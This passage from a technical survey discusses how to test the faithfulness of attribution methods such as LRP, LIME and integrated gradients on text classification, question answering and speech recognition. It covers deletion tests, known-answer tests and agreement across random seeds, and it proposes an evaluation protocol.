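Word error rate also counts every word difference equally. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (2025) points out that writing "um" where the reference has "umm" counts as a full error. When a damaged recording makes a recognizer produce long stretches of invented text, the rate can rise far above 100%. Fucci and colleagues capped it at 100%, which keeps a few such cases from dominating the average but hides any increase beyond that.

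The probability of the original transcript is sensitive to smaller changes. Either kind of recognizer can compute it, though the tester must supply the transcript to a token-by-token decoder. If the tester uses the logarithm of this probability, a fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 counts as much as a fall from 1 to 0.01, even though the transcript is already very unlikely at 0.01. Stopping after 20% of the input, as Lan and colleagues did with text, reduces this problem.

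A whole-transcript score can't show whether an explanation is specific to one word. Trinh and Mandel (2020), in *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition*, tested for this specificity by adding noise everywhere except the regions marked as important for a target word. If the explanation is specific to that word, the recognizer should still get it right but get the other words wrong. They then added noise only to the marked regions.

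One speech recognition test used 100 sentences from recorded meetings to compare two methods of finding the regions of audio important for recognizing a word. The first method found these regions by masking the speech with random noise, and the second marked the loudest parts of the word. When noise covered the least important 89% of the speech energy, the recognizer still got the target word right 29% of the time with the first method and 22% with the second.

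Fucci and colleagues object that in a token-by-token model, an error in one word can cause errors in later ones. A tester can avoid this problem by supplying the original transcript, and could then compare the fall in the target word's log-probability with the average fall for the other words.

### Why deletion tests are not neutral

Zhou and Shah (2022) proved in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that no explanation can beat leave-one-out on two deletion tests. One checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted class, and the other measures how well the relevance scores agree with the effects of removing each word alone. A high correlation with leave-one-out values is therefore a weak argument for an explanation unless someone wants to know the effect of removing single units.

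The advantage is smaller when a test removes many units. Zhou and Shah used beam search to find word rankings that did as well as possible on the difference between two scores, one for removing the top words and one for adding them to an empty text. On film reviews with RoBERTa, the results were:

| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 |
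| Leave-one-out | 0.469 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.006 |

Leave-one-out scored well below LIME and SHAP, which remove many words at once. A direct search does best, so if the score were all that mattered, nobody would need LRP or any other explanation method. Zhou and Shah accept this conclusion and recommend the search, which also did well on other tests.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method based on zeroing should in theory set the upper limit when a test measures changes in probability. This advantage may weaken when the test only counts changes in the predicted class. A coarse measure such as word error rate may therefore favour masking methods less and make the comparison fairer, but it also misses more of the changes in the model's output.

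Two reasonable deletion tests can even rank the same explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove. Suppose a review gets 0.6 points for "very negative" if it contains "dull" or "boring" or both, and another 0.4 if it contains "slow". It contains all three, so its score is 1. One explanation picks out "dull" and another picks out "slow":

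| Word picked out | Score with only this word | Score without this word |
|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| "slow" | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right test depends on what the explanation is meant to show about the model. "Dull" is better if the explanation should be enough to produce the score, and "slow" is better if the score should depend on it. For the passage about the bridge, someone checking that an answer has support would want to know whether the marked sentence is enough to produce it, while someone looking for the cause of an error would want to know whether the error disappears when the marked words are removed.

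### Tests with known answers

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) avoided deletion in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* by building inputs for which they knew roughly where the evidence was. To make these hybrid documents, they shuffled sentences from Yelp reviews or newsgroup posts and joined ten at a time. If a network assigned a hybrid document to the electronics newsgroup, the word that the explanation ranked most relevant should lie in a sentence from that newsgroup.

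Their second test used about 1.4 million Wikipedia sentences, cut off just before the verb. The network predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural, and a good explanation should mark the subject as the most relevant word. Arras and colleagues later used the same idea to compare LRP rules on transformers.

For LSTMs, the share of cases in which each method's top word was in the right place was:

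| Method | Yelp reviews | Newsgroup posts | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Removing one word | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Zeroing one word | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Last word before the verb | – | – | 0.66 |

LRP, in the version from the 2017 sentiment work, did well on both the hybrid documents and verb agreement. LIMSSE, Poerner and colleagues' own method, fits a linear model to the network's outputs for sequences of up to six words. It scored highest on the hybrid documents but did no better on verb agreement than always choosing the last word, because a short sequence often leaves out the subject. A method can therefore do very well on sentiment and fail on a task that depends on distant words, as question answering often does.

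The known answers are only approximately right. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and "few" is a good clue to a plural verb although it isn't the subject. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparison between methods more than the absolute scores. They also prefer these tests to human labels, because people may not mark the words a network uses. In one newsgroup post, an explanation marked the surname "Kolstad" as evidence for the electronics newsgroup, but the human annotator did not. Of the name's 13 appearances in the collection, 11 were in that newsgroup, so the network had probably learned to use it.

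A model may not use all the evidence that a test's designer put in the input. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both determined the correct class. The network reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edge, so a faithful explanation would have failed a test that expected both. Zhang and colleagues solve this by setting a network's weights by hand. For a large trained model, a tester can at least change the supposed evidence and keep only the inputs for which this changes the output.

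### Proposals for passages and recordings

The following counterparts are proposals, not published tests of LRP.

For question answering, one could join passages about two bridges, one that took eight years to build and one that took six, and ask how long one of them took, using its name. The target score is the logit for "eight" minus the logit for "six". Replacing the name in the question with the other bridge's name should reverse the answer. If it does, the name should get high relevance. A program that only marks the answer would fail this test, although it would score very well on span overlap.

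One could also change the answer in the passage from "eight" to "nine". If the model still answers "eight", it is probably relying on memory, so the passage is unsuitable for testing whether the relevance scores are highest on the evidence.

A recording made by joining two utterances is the speech counterpart of a hybrid document. Relevance for a word in the second utterance should fall mostly in that part of the recording. The test is easy because a method that only tracks time would pass it, but failing it would be a serious fault.

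Homophones would be a harder test. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) studied French words such as "livre" and "livres" (book and books), which sound the same, so a recognizer has to choose the spelling from other words, such as the article before the noun. The study measured how models mix information from different positions and did not test LRP, but the same sentences would suit an LRP test. If the target is the plural logit minus the singular logit, relevance should fall on the article and not on the noun.

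Mohebbi and colleagues found that encoder-only models captured these cues in their internal vectors, while in encoder-decoder models this happened mostly in the decoder. The test for Whisper should therefore count relevance as correct if it falls on either the sound of the article or the article in the text so far.

### Phoneme labels as ground truth

TIMIT, the collection of read sentences that Bharadhwaj used, includes labels for where each phoneme begins and ends. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, used these labels to test explanations of a phoneme recognizer. They took the same sentence from all 630 speakers and compared three versions of LIME. Each version silences random segments of the audio, records whether a given phoneme still appears in the output, and fits a linear model to find which segments matter for that phoneme.

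The basic version silences segments anywhere in the recording. The second silences only segments within a sliding window, and the third also replaces the labelled segments with equal slices of 70 milliseconds. The table gives the share of phonemes whose labelled segment was among the top-ranked ones:

| Method | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| LIME with a window | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
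| LIME with a window and equal slices | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Random ranking | 0–0.03 | 0.06–0.12 | 0.13–0.16 |

All three versions did far better than chance, but the best result is partly due to easier scoring. Nearly 40% of the labelled segments overlap more than one slice, usually two, and finding any one of those slices counts as a success. Random rankings gained little from this, but a method that points to roughly the right place could gain much more, because the boundary between two phonemes often falls inside a slice.

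Neighbouring sounds may also be valid evidence for a recognizer. A vowel's pronunciation depends on the consonants around it, and the recognizer's language model uses the order of phonemes. Wu and colleagues' results include a likely example. When the recognizer wrote "uw" for "er", the segments that most often ranked highest included the "d" and "aa" shortly after the error. Scored against the labels, this explanation would fail, but it could correctly show why the recognizer went wrong. A tester could therefore report how relevance declines with distance from the labelled segment, and silence the neighbouring sounds to see whether the recognizer's output changes.

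The scores also depend on the recognizer. Basic LIME ranked the labelled segment first for 42% of men's phonemes and 35% of women's. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data, in which 70% of the speakers are men. They did not test LRP. They also warn that their approach is hard to extend to full transcripts, where a word may depend on distant speech and no one can label all the evidence for it.

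### Agreement across random seeds

One way to test explanations without ground truth is to train a model several times and compare the explanations from each run. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, fine-tuned wav2vec2 with nine random seeds for each task. The tasks were identifying a speaker's gender, identifying which of 40 people was speaking, and classifying the action, object and location in a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task.

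For each pair of models, the researchers measured the overlap between the two explanations' top-ranked 20% of a recording. Random rankings would overlap by about 20%. They tested saliency maps, integrated gradients, LIME and feature ablation, which removes one unit at a time. The units were waveform samples, spectrogram values or the outputs of the model's first layers, taken individually or grouped into 20-millisecond frames or whole words.

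Agreement was mostly below 60%. Integrated gradients usually did best but stayed below 50% on most tasks, and LIME was often barely above chance. Averaging the scores within each word did not help. One exception was integrated gradients on the outputs of the first layers for gender, where median agreement was about 70%, though results varied widely between pairs of models.

Silencing whole words to explain spoken commands was the only condition that gave consistently acceptable agreement, and even there agreement was lower for locations. Commands depend on particular words, so the models can't differ much, whereas a speaker's voice is present throughout the recording.

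Low agreement does not prove the explanations are bad. Shen and colleagues assume that the models use the same evidence because they began with the same pretrained weights and gave nearly identical outputs. But the networks in Zhang and colleagues' argument show that equal accuracy does not guarantee this. One model might identify a speaker from the vowels and another from the "s" sounds, so faithful explanations of the two would disagree. The models also agreed much less on the few recordings that at least one of them got wrong.

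High agreement doesn't prove faithfulness either, since a method that always marked the loudest frames would agree with itself perfectly.

Two further checks could show whether the explanations disagree because of randomness in LIME or because the models use different evidence. Running LIME twice on the same model with different random masks would show how much of the disagreement comes from that randomness, which LRP doesn't have. The second check is to remove the frames that model A's explanation ranks highest from the input to both models, then repeat this with model B's top frames. If removing A's top frames hurts A more than B, and removing B's hurts B more than A, the models probably use different evidence.

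### A protocol for all three tasks

A fair comparison should change the task while keeping the network the same. An audio-language model such as Qwen2-Audio makes this possible because it can classify a written review, answer a question about a passage and transcribe a recording. Lee and colleagues have rules for whisper-small and for all 1,787 steps in Llama-3.2-1B, so most of the rules for Qwen2-Audio's speech encoder and language model probably already exist.

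The proposed set-up is:

| | Sentiment analysis | Question answering | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Written review | Question and joined passages about two bridges | Two joined utterances |
| Target score | "Positive" minus "negative", or the reverse | Answer minus the other bridge's answer | Word minus a similar-sounding rival |
| Input units | About 20 phrases | About 20 phrases | About 20 slices of time |
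| Replacements | Zero vectors; deletion | Zero vectors; deletion | Average energy; noise |
| Known answer | Source of each sentence in a hybrid review | Bridge's name in the question | Utterance that contains the word |

The target is always a difference between two logits, so the outputs should start with different tokens. For speech, the transcript before the target word stays fixed. The test would then go as follows:

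1. Compare CP-LRP and AttnLRP, each with the epsilon rule and the gamma rule, on a separate set of reviews. Choose the best of the four combinations and use it unchanged on all three tasks.
2. Run the other three combinations on every task too, along with random rankings, leave-one-out and simple baselines. The baselines mark the answer in a passage or the loudest slices of a recording.
3. Compute relevance for every token and spectrogram cell, then add it up within each unit. For speech, continue the backward pass through the audio encoder, and record how much relevance goes to the earlier text.
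4. Remove one unit at a time in both orders, and record the target score after each step. Repeat this with the second replacement.
5. Use beam search to find the highest and lowest possible average scores for each input, and divide the area between the curves by their difference. With 20 units and five orders kept at each step, each search takes about 1,000 runs. With hundreds of frames it would take far more, which is why the units are so large.
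6. Run the known-answer tests, using only inputs for which changing the evidence changes the output.

The central step is choosing the LRP rules using only the reviews. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) used a deletion test to choose the best combination of LRP rules separately for each of three models. That is sensible for someone who wants good explanations of those models, but it can't show whether rules chosen for one model also work for another.

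Fixing the settings in advance also reduces the chance of error. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that small, innocent-looking changes to a test's settings can greatly alter its results, and proposes ranking methods by their results across many settings. Here, a combination of rules should count as better only if it scores better with both replacements.

If the combination chosen on reviews does about as well as the best one on the other tasks, the rules carry over. If it falls behind only on speech, the cause could be the audio or the transcription task. To separate the two, one could record people reading the reviews aloud and use the model to classify the sentiment of the recordings. The input would then be audio, but the target score would be the same as for the written reviews.
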